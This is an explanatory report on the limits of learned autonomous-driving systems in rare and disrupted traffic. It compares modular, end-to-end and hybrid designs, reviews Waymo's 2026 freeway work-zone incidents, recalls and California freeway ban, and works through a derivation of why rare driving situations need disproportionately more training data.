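# Limits of data-driven driving systems in chaotic, unpredictable traffic

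## What is a data-driven driving system, and what counts as an edge case?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole task of driving, within stated conditions, without a human having to supervise it. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote much of the driving behaviour by hand, as rules for keeping a gap, yielding and slowing down for signs. A data-driven system instead learns its behaviour, such as how early to brake for a queue, from examples. A training procedure adjusts the internal numbers of a model, nowadays a large neural network, until its output comes close to what people did in recorded drives, or until it scores well in simulated ones.

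In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) date the decisive turn towards learned driving to 2024 and 2025. They object to rules mainly because possible traffic situations have no practical limit, so engineers can spend years adding rules for rare ones and never finish. But a recording of any length also leaves out some situations. These omissions are more serious on a freeway, because a car at 65 miles an hour covers about 29 metres every second, which leaves little time to correct an error.

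### One lane closure, three designs

Suppose such a car is in the right-hand lane, with a truck alongside on the left, when a slanting line of cones comes into clear view 150 metres ahead. A road crew has closed the lane. The car will reach the cones in about five seconds, and before then it has to slow down or find a gap and move over.

A modular system handles this with separate programs that run in sequence. Localisation matches sensor readings against a stored map and places the car in the right-hand lane, which the map shows as open. Perception finds the cones and the truck and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts the truck's path over the next several seconds. Planning computes a path and a speed for the car, and control turns them into steering, throttle and brake commands. Perception usually consists of trained networks, and prediction often does too, but the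 classical planner uses hand-written rules and penalties that engineers assign to things like hard braking. When the car errs, an engineer can inspect what each program passed to the next. The drawback is that someone must have foreseen the situation. By human convention, a row of cones closes a lane even if the gaps are wide enough for a car. The planner receives a list of objects, so without a rule for that convention it treats the gaps as open road.

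An end-to-end model replaces the separate stages with one trained network that maps sensor data to a planned path, or directly to steering and speed. In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), described such a network, which takes in raw video and outputs the next action without an explicit step for finding vehicles or road boundaries. By his count, thirty seconds of input can amount to two billion tokens, the small units into which the model divides its input. The network has to reduce these to about two, the next steering and the next acceleration. It can steer around a cone without having to label it as one, because it learned from recordings in which drivers moved over in similar situations.

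Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a stage of imitation learning, which fits the network to what human drivers did, followed by a stage of reinforcement learning. The second stage trains the network on difficult cases from the fleet and from simulation, using a reward formula that favours wide safety margins and smooth progress. Engineers write that formula, so part of the system is still designed by hand.

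Elluswamy defends the design by arguing that people cannot write down what they want from a driver. A car can brake early and gently for an obstacle or late and hard, and the right choice depends on speed and circumstance. He also shows a Tesla steering around a puddle by crossing into an empty oncoming lane, and he thinks nobody could sensibly set a fixed penalty for that trade-off. Information is also lost between modules, because perception may detect an object with only partial confidence, and it is hard to carry that uncertainty through to the planner. Merging ahead of a lane closure requires this sort of judgement about trade-offs, and the argument is a good one for ordinary days.

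It is weaker where the network has learned the wrong association. In *Driving The Long Tail*, written for the driving-technology supplier Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) warn of shortcut learning, such as a model that bases "stop" or "go" on what surrounding drivers do instead of what they are reacting to. Such a network could get past cone lines for months by following the car in front, then fail at the same cones when there is no car to follow.

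A hybrid system combines learned parts with rules, maps or separate safety checks. The fullest public account is Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). In Waymo's system, one learned component fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into a list of objects and into embeddings, which are strings of numbers with no fixed human meaning. Another, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, more slowly supplies information about unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside lanes that are physically clear. A decoder uses the output of both components to generate the car's trajectory. Waymo trains the system with error signals that pass through all of these components, as in an end-to-end model. Unlike such a model, it also keeps explicit objects and a graph of the road alongside the embeddings, and a separate onboard layer verifies each trajectory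 before the car follows it.

The stored map is out of date at the cones because it shows the lane as open. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as a "prior" that frees computing power for whatever is new on the road. Because the map is only one input, the live sensors can overrule it. If the learned part still proposed a path through the cones, the validation layer would test that path against physical constraints and traffic law and could block it, but only if some part of the system had registered the cones. Waymo calls the validation layer a "hard backstop" but also "AI-based", so it is less distinct from the learned driver than the first phrase suggests.

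### Who builds which

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, runs its hybrid design without a driver and rejects the pure end-to-end design as a black box. Tesla (2025) describes its approach as a camera-only architecture with neural networks trained on data from its customers' cars. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end networks. Mobileye, according to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, holds that more data and larger models are necessary but insufficient, and that added structure such as maps and separate perception outputs makes learning more efficient.

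These positions come from companies with something to sell. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that end-to-end networks alone do not meet the company's safety standard for a service of its size. Waymo's post gives no test figures for that comparison, and Axios observes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour the company with the longest record. Tesla's description of its rivals calls for the same caution. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports Elluswamy's claim that most of them separate perception, planning and control. Waymo's early system fit that description, but its engineers now call such designs "modular spaghetti".

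Few deployed driving systems are purely data-driven, and Tesla's is the closest large example. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla replaced its hand-written freeway driving code with a fully end-to-end network only at the end of September 2024, months after doing so for city streets. The network still receives a route from a navigation system, and Tesla's engineers design the triggers that select which fleet scenes enter the training set. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, it put a safety driver in the passenger seat and had remote operators who could watch and intervene, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. A good result from such a service is therefore evidence about the network and these supports together.

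### With a supervisor and without one

Tesla also sells driver assistance, which people also call self-driving. It steers and brakes, but a human must supervise and remains responsible. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.48 million active subscriptions to its Full Self-Driving package. According to its footnotes, the supervised version requires active driver supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". The update also lists unsupervised robotaxi service in six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, and a service with a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area.

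Nebot and Berrio Perez use the label "L2++" for supervised systems that can perform the entire driving task from start to destination. The label comes from the industry's numbered levels, where Level 2 is driver assistance and Level 4 is driverless operation within limits. An L2++ car and a driverless car can look identical to a passenger for hours, but their errors are handled differently. If an assistance system does not respond to the cones, an attentive driver takes the wheel, and the event may be logged as an intervention. A driverless car has to resolve the scene itself, perform a minimal risk manoeuvre such as pulling over, or request remote assistance, in which people at a distance answer the car's queries or suggest a path. Waymo calls the step from assistance to full autonomy a "false summit", because human supervisors correct problems without noticing that they have done so. The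 remark suits Waymo's interests, but it is plainly right about the data, since a supervised mile shows what the car and driver can do together.

Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, describes a rider who spent 70 minutes on a ten-minute trip because the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, still cannot use highways. In late 2025 Elluswamy put the speed limit for Austin rides with nobody in the front seats at 40 miles an hour. A year later, UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* and Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* describe service zones that cover parts of cities, with mostly low-speed routes that largely avoid highways. Both draw on Electrek,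 which also published Lambert's story, so they are not independent confirmation. They also report that Tesla now expects customers' own cars to drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, and then only inside the robotaxi zones.

An ODD is a powerful human-written rule, because a car that never enters a freeway never meets a freeway lane closure. It also affects what evidence is available. Tesla's system, the leading end-to-end one, has driven freeways mainly under human supervision. One exception is a delivery that Elluswamy describes, in which a new car drove itself from the factory to a customer's home in Austin, a trip of 20 to 30 minutes that included a highway. Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September 2026, UA.News reports, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo's hybrid system. Most driverless evidence about freeways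 and disrupted traffic therefore comes from hybrid systems.

### What an edge case is

In general engineering, an edge case is a problem that occurs at an extreme of operation. Among makers of self-driving cars, the term has come to mean "rare" or "unusual", and is sometimes used as an excuse. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman draws on some 30 years of work on the safety of such vehicles to propose a stricter meaning. He defines an edge case as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, whether or not people find it unusual. High-visibility vests and lines of traffic cones are everyday sights, but they are edge cases for a model whose training drives avoided construction zones.

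Koopman pictures the training data as clusters of points on a chart, one cluster for dry days and another for wet ones. New situations can fall outside the clusters in several ways.

Some edge cases fall in a gap between known conditions. A road still damp after rain is neither dry nor properly wet, and a model trained without examples of damp roads may treat it arbitrarily as one or the other. Others are outliers, such as a frozen or flooded road for a model trained in sun and rain, and are so far from everything recorded that the model has nothing to extrapolate from. Engineers call both kinds out-of-distribution, and they call the mismatch between the situations in training and those on the road distribution shift. The standard remedy is to record the missing conditions.

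That remedy works less well for events that are a normal part of traffic but too rare to turn up in a sample. Dry pavement, for example, is sometimes slippery because of spilled oil or sand. Koopman compares the problem to learning the payouts of the Powerball lottery from a million tickets. The sample will probably include a $50,000 prize but almost certainly not the grand prize, whose odds are 1 in 292,201,338. He estimates that the risk of dying in a car crash roughly equals the chance of winning the grand prize with three tickets bought for every mile driven. That is about one death per 97 million miles. A recording of a few million miles would probably contain no fatal crash and still seem complete.

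Edge cases also include new combinations of ordinary things. Any good training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a person rests a hand on a stop sign fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and then go. If a road worker holds the same sign on a loose pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The correct behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Similarly, cones close a lane when they are standing in it, but not when they are stacked on the back of a moving truck. A hundred ordinary elements make 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. Most of these require no special behaviour, but nobody has a list of the ones that do.

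Koopman stretches the definition by writing that, unless equipment is defective, any mistake by the car shows by definition that it met an edge case. He expects objections, and one is that a model can fail on things that are common in its data, for instance because it learned a shortcut from them. If every error counts as an edge case, the claim that edge cases cause errors is circular. The definition is more useful when people can apply it before a failure, by looking at the data.

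### Why rare events matter

The term "long tail" describes a very large number of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. As a hypothetical example, if there were 10,000 kinds of hazard and a car met each one once in 100 million miles, it would meet a hazard every 10,000 miles on average, which is less than many Americans drive in a year. A large fleet also encounters rare events often. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week, and at that rate an event that happens once in a million miles can be expected every week.

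Severity matters as well as frequency. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen and lies in the road, facing oncoming traffic. That scene has a very small probability, *p*. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the data, so failing on this scene every time raises the average by only about *p*, and training does almost nothing to correct the fault. The average time between failures may also look acceptable. Yet the fault is systematic, so the model will fail again the next time it encounters a fallen rider. A model with equally few errors scattered at random would have the same failure rate per mile, but the two models differ greatly in safety.

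One question in the dispute over data-driven driving is whether learning alone can cover the long tail of rare cases. Nebot and Berrio Perez think early operating evidence favours end-to-end learning here, though much of that evidence comes from cars with a supervisor at the wheel. Elluswamy shows a freeway clip in which a car ahead spins towards a barrier, and the Tesla is already braking at about 4 metres per second squared before that car hits the barrier and rebounds into the Tesla's lane. The clip is impressive, but the company chose it. Koopman doubts that anyone will solve the problem in the foreseeable future, and adds that retraining on a known failure does not always fix it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take a position in between. They expect learning to cover the long tail, but only if engineers use tools to search for rare cases instead of waiting for them to occur.

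If learning alone is not enough, it could be supplemented with measures already in use on the road, including maps, extra sensors, independent checks on the planned path, a narrower ODD and remote assistants. Koopman considers remote assistants so essential that he calls today's robotaxis a hybrid of computer and human driver. Each of these measures can fail in its own way, and at freeway speed each has only seconds to work.

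## What does the road record show on freeways and in disrupted traffic?

In 2026, Waymo's driverless cars encountered lane closures like the one in the earlier example on real freeways. The company has told regulators that its cars drove into closed lanes or work zones at least 24 times, and it has reported no collisions in these events. They matter because they happened on freeways with nobody at the wheel, and because the problem recurred after a fix.

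Waymo was still fairly new to freeways. It began freeway trips without a safety driver in Phoenix in 2024, with employees as the first passengers, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that wider service began in November 2025 in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Miami followed in May 2026 and Austin in September.

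Much of the detail comes from defect reports. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and describe a remedy. People call this a recall even when the remedy is a software update. Waymo writes the reports about its own cars, so they are good evidence that the listed events happened. They are weaker evidence about causes, because Waymo explains those in only a sentence or two.

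### Thirteen entries in the spring

The first group of events happened in Phoenix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted on 17 June, Waymo lists one car on 11 April and five on 19 April that drove past signs for planned ramp closures and into freeway work zones. According to Waymo, the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had measures in place to improve its awareness of closures.

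On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that closed the lane next to theirs. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the following day, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

Elliot Slade told CBS San Francisco that he and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when the lanes began to merge among construction signs and lights. He said he could see police in the distance, and the car sped up. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that police chased the car, which eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. This is a frightened passenger's recollection, but it matches Waymo's description of the defect, that a car may enter a freeway work zone and "drive at speed"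 there.

Waymo says the Bay Area entries happened because the system failed to recognise the work zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the car never recognised the work zone, more recorded examples of work zones might fix the problem. If it registered the cones but gave more weight to avoiding something else, such as a truck drifting towards it, more pictures of cones would do little, because the fault would lie in how the system ranks dangers. Because Waymo joins the two causes with "and/or" and does not name the other hazards, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the seven entries each cause explains.

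The answer would also matter for judging Waymo's validation layer, which stopped none of these cars from entering. If the system failed to recognise the cones, that would easily explain why. A ranking failure would raise more doubt about the design, because it would mean that the system had the cones in its model of the road and still approved a path between them.

Five of the six Phoenix entries happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Waymo estimates in the filing that 100 percent of the recalled vehicles have the defect, because they all run its fifth-generation driving system. Cars running the same program are likely to repeat the first car's mistake at a closure until the crew removes it or someone at the company intervenes. Most human drivers would probably read a badly signed closure correctly even if the driver ahead had misread it.

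### The June repair and the autumn entries

Waymo described the remedy in the amended report it sent to NHTSA on 2 July. New software recognized freeway work zones better, weighed them more appropriately against other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and gave remote assistants more scope to help a car that had entered a closure.

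Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Press accounts of the return are less precise, and Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places it in "the summer". The dates are compatible because the return was gradual, and riders in some cities may not have seen freeway routes again until July.

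*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives figures from the new recall, 26E086, for the next closed-lane incidents that Waymo reported: eight between 1 October and 6 November, then three more on 9 November. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. It includes cars with the newer sixth-generation system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth generation.

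Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper article that draws partly on Rivers' outlet, reports that in the first eight cases the cars failed to correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. It adds that on 6 November Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could drive, to keep them away from such lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into work areas marked with cones. Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

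Accounts differ on when three Waymo cars entered a work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, in early November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press story in The Straits Times, reports that California officials date the event to 5 November, which would place the three cars among the first eight. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, puts it in the previous week, which would better fit the three entries of 9 November. Waymo's total is eleven in either case.

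### California closes its freeways to Waymo

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active work zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present.

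Groveman also told KQED that the latest incidents followed earlier restrictions and the corrective actions taken after 18 May. These failed corrections seem to have mattered a lot to the department, since it had allowed Waymo back onto the freeways after the first repair. To lift the restriction, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, found no timetable for that review.

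The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo announced that it had also suspended freeway driving elsewhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that five of the company's 13 operating areas had freeway service. Waymo's cars had probably stopped using freeways days before the announcement. Tiền Phong reports that all 4,488 had received an interim remedy by 11 November, and Rivers says this remedy removed their ability to use highways.

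Waymo called the events "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that the Route 101 entries had caused no injuries or collisions. It kept running its service on city streets and continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. It filed the recall on 19 November. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, said the company was still working on a permanent remedy. In early December, FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* mentioned the withdrawal from freeways but no return to them.

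### Patrol cars, hand signals and floodwater

On 6 November a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco met a closure that had no cones in a standard pattern, only moving police cars. In this kind of closure, called a traffic break, patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes with their lights on and hold back everything behind them, for instance while a crew clears debris ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes it as a rolling roadblock. The Waymo tried to pass. According to Rivers, it moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

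Drivers on ordinary freeways learn that they can overtake a slow vehicle when there is room. During a traffic break, overtaking is wrong, and the only clue is how the patrol cars move. The June remedy improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break on an otherwise normal freeway doesn't meet that condition, at least as Waymo worded it. The remedy apparently covers only part of the problem, which is to recognise that someone with authority has closed the road, by whatever means.

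Another recall, 26E087, concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* recounts a collision on 8 May, based on the filing. A police officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped fully at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. Once the intersection ahead appeared clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

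The system had recognised the officer's signal and responded correctly, but it later failed because it did not retain the order while the officer was out of view. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo found this weakness in its analysis and knows of no other collision that resulted from it. A human driver would remember being told to wait. An engineer could write a rule that a stop order lasts until an officer cancels it. A learned model can acquire the same behaviour, but it needs some way to retain the order for the whole wait. Thirty seconds of video, the span in Elluswamy's example of Tesla's input, may be too short at a busy junction.

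Waymo sent out the update between mid-September and early November and filed the recall only afterwards, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The failure resembles one described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in which cars that had stopped for school buses started moving again too early.

On 20 April an unoccupied Waymo on a flooded road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed down and kept going. Engadget reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo describes the defect the same way, saying that on faster roads the car may slow but not stop for a lane it has detected as potentially impassable.

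When a car's system is unsure about an object, slowing down is often sensible because it gives the sensors more time and makes any impact milder. But a car that slows down before deep water still ends up in it. Better detection would not have been enough here, since the system already had the relevant information and slowed the car instead of stopping it.

Waymo first restricted where and when its cars could drive. On the day of the event, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads with a raised risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent remedy. These restrictions were quick to apply, but they depend on forecasting which roads will flood. CBS News reports that in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

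Disruption can also cause the opposite error, in which cars stop when they should keep moving, as some of Waymo's did during a power outage in San Francisco. Developers therefore cannot solve the problem by making cars slow down or stop more readily everywhere, because a car that mistakes roadside cones for a closure and stops in a live freeway lane also creates a hazard.

### How safe is the average mile?

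Despite these failures, Waymo's crash record looks very good. In June 2026 Engadget cited Waymo's claim that its cars have 92 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers do. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) gives the same result as a thirteenfold reduction, over more than 170 million miles. Potter reports that by November the company claimed 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury over its driverless miles.

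Each percentage comes from dividing one rate by another:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes per million miles ÷ human crashes per million miles)

Over a distance in which human drivers would have 100 serious crashes, a 92 percent reduction means 8 for Waymo's cars, and a 95 percent reduction means 5.

Waymo describes the human crash rate it uses for comparison as a statistically comparable benchmark, and the result depends heavily on that rate. It should come from similar places and kinds of road, and it should count crashes of the same severity. Minor crashes are difficult to compare because people often don't report them, while a company with sensors on every side of the car records nearly all of them. Serious crashes seldom go unrecorded, but they are far rarer, so chance affects their rate more.

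The size of the claimed gap gives some protection against errors in the benchmark. If the human rate Waymo uses for serious crashes were twice as high as it should be, the reduction would still be 84 percent instead of 92 percent. The benchmark would have to be more than twelve times too high to erase the advantage.

The percentages have less independent support than they appear to, because the outlets that print them are mostly repeating Waymo's claims. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* independently analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. It also reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road. A growing fleet can have more crashes even as its crash rate falls. The falling rate does not by itself establish how Waymo compares with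 human drivers.

The average also comes mainly from driving on city streets. Waymo opened freeways to a wider public only in November 2025 and withdrew from them twice within the following year. Freeway traffic has no crossing vehicles and few pedestrians, but its crashes happen at higher speeds, so a benchmark for city driving cannot be applied to freeways unchanged. The fleet-wide percentages cannot establish that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on an open freeway, though the cars may well be.

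### How a low crash rate and a repeated failure can both be true

The closed-lane events have not raised the crash rate, because a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anything adds miles but no crash, which lowers the rate slightly. A fleet could enter closed lanes many times without worsening its published safety record, until one of its cars hit a worker.

It helps to break the rate down. The number of crashes per mile that come from closed lanes is a product of three quantities:

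closures met per mile × chance of entering a closure × chance of a crash after entering

Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a closed lane once every 10,000 freeway miles, enters one closure in 100, and crashes after one entry in 100. It would then crash this way once every 100 million miles, which would barely change the company's crash total. But Koopman estimates one road death per 97 million miles, so if each of these crashes killed someone, this fault alone would cause about as many deaths per freeway mile as all causes combined in ordinary driving.

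Waymo serves over half a million trips a week, or roughly 2.9 million in the forty days from 1 October to 9 November. Its cars entered closed lanes eleven times in that period, about once in 260,000 trips, so Waymo's phrase "unusual circumstances" is fair from a passenger's point of view. The risk to a road worker behind the cones depends instead on how often an approaching Waymo fails to respect the closure. Eleven failures would be one in a thousand if the fleet met 11,000 closed lanes in those weeks, but one in ten if it met only 110. Waymo has reported the number of failures but not the number of closures its cars handled correctly, which would be better evidence of their competence than another million miles on open road.

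Luck may also have contributed to the absence of collisions. If one entry in ten led to a crash, there would still be about an 8 percent chance of seeing no crashes in 24 entries. That calculation assumes the entries are independent, but at least 15 of the 24 happened on just three dates, with cars running the same software and, on each date, probably meeting the same or similar closures. The 24 entries therefore amount to fewer than 24 separate trials, which makes the absence of collisions weaker evidence of safety.

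A comparison with human drivers is also missing. People drive into closed lanes too, when they are drunk, distracted or in a hurry. Rivers says people stay off the shoulder and stop for police "pretty reliably", which is plausible, but he gives no rate. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars have a recurring fault in closed lanes, but it does not show whether they enter such lanes more often than people do.

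The DMV's order was reasonable, though there is room for disagreement. The fault was present throughout Waymo's fleet, and one repair had failed to fix it. The danger in a work zone falls largely on crews who have only cones between them and the traffic, while a lower average crash rate mostly benefits passengers and other road users. A critic could argue that the state has taken a system with an excellent average record off freeways over a fault that has hurt nobody, and that some passengers will now ride with human drivers who crash more. That argument has force if Waymo's advantage on city streets extends to freeways, which nobody has publicly demonstrated. A published count of closures handled correctly would be a better basis for ending the order than a few months without incident.

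### What the record implies for purely learned driving

Waymo's system is a hybrid, so its failures do not by themselves prove that pure learning is unsafe. The cars that entered closed lanes had lidar, radar, a stored map, an onboard check on each path and people available to help remotely. Their record is most directly evidence against the idea that such additions are enough to make a learned driver safe around a work zone. It does not show how a system without them would have performed in the same work zones.

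The stated causes partly support both sides of the dispute. If a car ranked some other hazard above a line of cones, the reason could be a fixed penalty of the kind Elluswamy thinks nobody can set sensibly. The same events would also fit a preference for dodging nearby vehicles that the car learned from millions of open-road miles. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect ordinary training to leave that kind of fault in place. Waymo has not disclosed whether the faulty priority was set by people or learned in training.

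Waymo restricted its cars through maps and weather controls on the same day as the flood, and in November it took them off freeways altogether. People wrote both limits, and they worked faster than any retraining could have. A developer of purely learned driving can also use such limits, for example by drawing a boundary around the service area as Tesla does. These limits contain a failure but don't make the car any better at dealing with it.

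There is much less evidence on driverless operation of Tesla's camera-based, mostly learned system. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation of the Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect, and one that starts so early can rest on very little driving.

Tesla's supervised cars presumably encounter many freeway closures, but when a driver steers the car back from a gap in the cones, there is no event like Waymo's to report.

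Tesla's robotaxis have no driver whose interventions could mask their errors, but they had covered only about 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September. Waymo's 24 events in more than 200 million driverless miles come to roughly one per 8 million miles. At that rate, 2 million miles would produce about a quarter of an event, so a fleet with the same weakness would most likely have had no such events yet. Tesla's robotaxis also largely avoid highways, which lowers the expected number further.

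## Why does more driving data help so slowly with rare situations?

A driving model can learn from a situation only if the training data includes recordings of it. If a situation makes up a fraction *p* of all driving, *T* training examples will contain it about *pT* times. The probability that it never appears is about e^(−*pT*), so a million examples have a 37 percent chance of missing a one-in-a-million situation, and reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about three million examples.

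Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that a situation ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data. The count above gives only ten times as much, which a company with a large fleet could hope to collect.

### How ordinary driving drowns out a rare lesson

Their argument concerns stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network. After each example or small batch, it slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the error. After *T* steps, the network's learning is the sum of *T* small adjustments.

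Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a simple invented task to analyse how the nudges add up. Nine in ten examples are of one common kind and have two correct answers, each equally likely to appear in the recording. For instance, a driver behind a slow truck may reasonably stay there or overtake. The remaining tenth consists of many rare cases, each with a single correct answer.

A rare case that occurs with probability *p* at each training step pushes the network in the same direction every time, because its correct answer never changes. Over *T* steps, this produces a signal proportional to *pT*.

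The common examples also keep nudging the network after it has nothing left to learn from them. Suppose it correctly gives both answers a probability of one half. Each recording shows only one answer, so training nudges the network towards that answer, and a later recording nudges it back. These nudges average out to zero, but they don't cancel exactly. Like a walker who tosses a coin before each step to choose left or right, the network typically ends up about √*T* steps from where it began after *T* nudges. If the input consists of *d* numbers, a common nudge has a component of about 1/√*d* in the direction that matters for the rare case, so the accumulated noise in that direction is about √(*T*/*d*).

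signal ÷ noise ≈ *pT* ÷ √(*T*/*d*) = *p*√(*Td*)

The network learns the case reliably once this ratio reaches about 1. Solving for *T* gives the minimum amount of data, apart from a constant factor:

*T* ≥ 1 ÷ (*d* × *p*²)

Because *p* is squared, a case that is ten times rarer needs 100 times as much data. With *d* set to 100 for illustration, the two requirements compare as follows.

| Share of examples, *p* | Examples for one appearance on average, 1/*p* | Examples to outweigh the noise, 1/(*dp*²) |
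|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 100 million |

The noise requirement is the larger of the two only when *p* is below 1/*d*. For more common cases, the limit is how often they appear. In a network with thousands of input dimensions, the squared penalty would therefore not apply to moderately rare cases, but it would still apply to fatal freeway events, which are far rarer than one in a few thousand examples.

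### From one rare case to the whole tail

A car meets many kinds of rare case, so the important measure is how fast the total error falls. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the rare cases follow a Zipf distribution, in which the case of rank *i* has a probability proportional to *i*^(−β), with β greater than 1. The tenth most common case is a hundred times rarer than the first if β is 2, but only about eighteen times rarer if β is 1.25. A smaller β therefore puts more of the total probability far down the list, which is called a heavier tail.

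Suppose that training has taught the network every case down to rank *i* and nothing beyond it. The remaining error ε is the combined probability of all the cases it has not learned, which is roughly *i*^(1−β). Rearranging this gives the probability of the case it has to learn next:

*p* ≈ ε^(β/(β−1))

Putting that into the noise requirement gives

*T* ≥ 1 ÷ (*d* × ε^(2β/(β−1)))

For β = 2, the exponent is 2 × 2 ÷ 1 = 4, so halving the error takes 2⁴ = 16 times as much data. For β = 1.25, the exponent is 2 × 1.25 ÷ 0.25 = 10, so halving the error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much. Equivalently, the error falls as *T*^(−0.25) when β = 2 and as *T*^(−0.1) when β = 1.25.

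Noise accounts for only part of this. If the network only had to see each case a fixed number of times, *T* would grow as 1/*p*, and the same substitution would give exponents of 2 and 5. Halving the error would then take 4 times as much data for β = 2 and 32 times as much for β = 1.25. The ambiguous common examples square those factors, raising them to 16 and 1,024. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua contrast their result with a classical rate at which doubling the data halves the error, but a heavy tail rules out that rate even when every label is clear.

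### What the derivation assumes

The network in the derivation has one hidden layer, while real driving models have many. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture, but do not prove, that extra layers make the problem worse because noise compounds from one layer to the next. In the ideal network they construct, each group of rare cases has its own neuron, which outputs zero for every common example. Gradient descent does not change a neuron's incoming weights while its output is zero, so common examples would stop disturbing it. The noise calculation therefore describes a network that has not yet separated the rare cases from the common ones, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not work out how long that stage lasts.

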